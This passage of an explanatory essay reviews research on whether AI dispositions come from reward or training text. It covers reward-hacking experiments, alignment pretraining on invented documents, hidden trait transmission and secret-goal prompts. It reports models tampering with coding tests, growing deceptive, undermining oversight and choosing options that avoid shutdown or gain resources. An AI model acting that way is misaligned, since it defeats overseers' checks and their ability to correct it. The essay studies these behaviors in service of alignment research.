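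Findings on models' preferences are more mixed. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models chose more consistently. For instance, a larger model that preferred A to B and B to C also tended to prefer A to C. That same year, Ariba Khan and colleagues found that models' apparent cultural values changed considerably depending on how the questions were presented.

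Both findings can be true, since a model's choices may be orderly within one format and change in another. Consistency alone doesn't prove that a model has a drive, because a model that accurately simulated a fictional miser with consistent preferences would also make consistent choices.

### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. It may be the best place to look for drives created by reward, because developers would not choose to teach it. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on realistic coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways when they learned to cheat.

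In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with four openly available models. In one version, a prompt described the possible cheats and told the model not to use them. In the other, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. They then rewarded the models for passing coding tests that could be cheated.

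All four models learned to cheat under most training settings with the prompts, and two did with the documents. The wider effects were much less consistent. After document training, two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model had overall misalignment scores of 12.8% and 10.0%, but scored 65% and 39% on the Frame Colleague test. The model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a comparison run where cheating was impossible, so cheating may not account for the whole increase.

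Two of the four models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before they received any reward, which is evidence that text contributes to the effect. Wang and colleagues had also found that a model trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but gave no misaligned answers on their main test.

A bad habit learned through reward can therefore spread well beyond the task that produced it, but not reliably enough to show that reward creates a general drive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions an Anthropic model that cheated in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary chat, as one would expect if its disposition depended on circumstances. The experiments described here do not rule out that more varied or much longer reward training might produce something more general.

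### Teaching by description and explanation

Developers can also shape a model's behavior by training it on descriptions of that behavior. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many differently worded statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

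Anthropic uses written explanation on a larger scale. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and has firm rules only for a few especially high-stakes cases.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, which post-training then draws out. They think this matters because fiction has many dangerous machines and few that are comfortable with being switched off or modified. Creating a character this way is closer to how a culture passes on its values than rewarding single answers is. Developers could test what the explanations add by training one copy of a model on rules with explanations and another on the same rules without them, then comparing how the copies handle cases that no rule covers.

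### Four questions for one disposition

Heyes's method of asking whether a learner's surroundings contain enough information can help distinguish a learned disposition from a drive. It leads to four questions:

1. Does the tendency change when the training data changes?
2. Does it transfer to unfamiliar settings?
3. Does it survive further training?
4. Does it appear when developers remove examples of it from the data?

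If a model learned a disposition from its training text, the disposition should change when the text changes, and weaken or disappear when the text contains no examples of it. A drive should appear even without such examples, transfer widely and survive much retraining. No single test result is enough to tell the two apart, because a well-learned disposition can also transfer widely and survive retraining.

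Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide data on all four questions in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more received ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

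The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with a good and a bad option for an AI assistant. The researchers designed the bad options to serve many possible goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and none were written for the other 1,503. The percentages in the table show how often the models chose the bad option.

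| Question | Documents about well-behaved AI | Documents about badly behaved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change with the data? | Yes: from 45% to 9% | Slightly: from 45% to 51% |
| Does it transfer to questions without matching documents? | Yes: from 40% to 6% | No: 40% with or without the documents |
| Does it survive post-training? | Yes: 9%, compared with 34% for the model given ordinary text | No: the model ended up better behaved than the one given ordinary text |

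For the fourth question, the model trained without most AI-related text chose the bad option on 31% of questions with matching documents and 22% of those without.

These percentages are easy to misread because guessing between two options would give 50%. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first would also score 50%. Suppose a model picks the good option in a proportion *k* of cases and guesses in the rest. It will then choose the bad option at a rate of (1 − *k*)/2. A rate of 45% gives a *k* of 10%, 31% gives 38%, and 9% gives 82%.

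On this reading, the good examples taught a clear disposition, while the bad examples left the model close to guessing. The 51% is therefore weak evidence that stories about dangerous AI create a motive to do harm. The results for separate topics also matter, because an average near 50% could come from strong preferences in opposite directions, such as good choices about honesty and bad choices about power.

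The good disposition transferred well to new questions, but these had the same format as the others and were also about AI safety. This is a less demanding test than transfer to unfamiliar settings, such as managing files or running a business over several days. The models were too small to be tested in such settings.

The disposition also survived post-training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. This training mostly taught helpfulness and refusal of dangerous requests, so it did not directly oppose the disposition. The result shows that what a model learns from text can last, but not that it would withstand a determined attempt to remove it. Tice and colleagues found no sign that their method protected models against emergent misalignment.

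The answer to the fourth question gives little support for a drive. If the model had formed a general motive for survival or power without examples, it should have chosen the bad option in more than half of the cases. It chose the good option in 69% of one group and 78% of the other, perhaps because ordinary text about people already describes what a decent helper would do. But a small model may be unable to work out that staying switched on serves its goals, so this result can't settle what a more capable model would do.

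Removing visible examples may also fail to remove their influence. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* extends the experiment in which lists of numbers passed on a preference for owls. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the remaining lists could still become misaligned. This transmission generally requires two models that started from the same network, so it is a more serious problem for developers who train new models on the output of related ones than for Tice and colleagues, who trained theirs from scratch.

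The evidence suggests a learned disposition, because the behavior changed greatly with the training text, applied to new questions of the same kind, and lasted through ordinary post-training. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

### What retraining and wording can't prove

Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with only about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. The ease of this reversal doesn't show that the tendency came from culture, just as the experiments that retrained people's imitation didn't show where imitation came from.

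Retraining can also hide a tendency without removing it. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same improvement by retraining on correct health advice, which left 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the health advice had mostly suppressed the broader misbehaviour, and this model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Resistance to retraining also doesn't prove that reward created a drive, because the disposition in Tice's experiment came from text and survived retraining. A better test would produce the same tendency at the same strength in two copies of a model, using text for one and reward for the other. Researchers could then retrain both copies on identical examples and measure how quickly the tendency faded. If it faded equally fast in both, they couldn't use ease of retraining to tell where a tendency came from.

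A model's words are an equally poor guide to its motives. Marks and colleagues describe how a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so the claim must have come from learned descriptions of people. A model's statement that it fears being switched off could have the same origin.

In another example, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded making paperclips, but they are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The prompt also implied that there was a secret goal, so the model only had to supply a plausible one.

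Lin makes the general point that similar output from people and language models doesn't show that similar processes produced it. Gupta and colleagues note that a model that appears motivated may be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a rule such as "finish the task", or pursuing a goal of its own. To tell these apart, researchers can clarify the instruction, remove the role and reward stopping early. A model with its own goal should keep pursuing it after all three changes. It should also find new means when the usual ones fail, even if nobody has mentioned the goal.

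Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of a model's goal-directed behaviour belongs to the character it plays. On one view, the network only simulates the assistant, so understanding the assistant's motives would be enough to predict what the system does. On another, the network has aims of its own and plays the assistant because doing so serves them. Helpful answers and reassuring words would fit both views, so they are poor evidence for either. Researchers could tell the two apart only in situations where the assistant's apparent aims and the network's led to different actions, and they would need some idea of the network's hidden aims to design such a situation.
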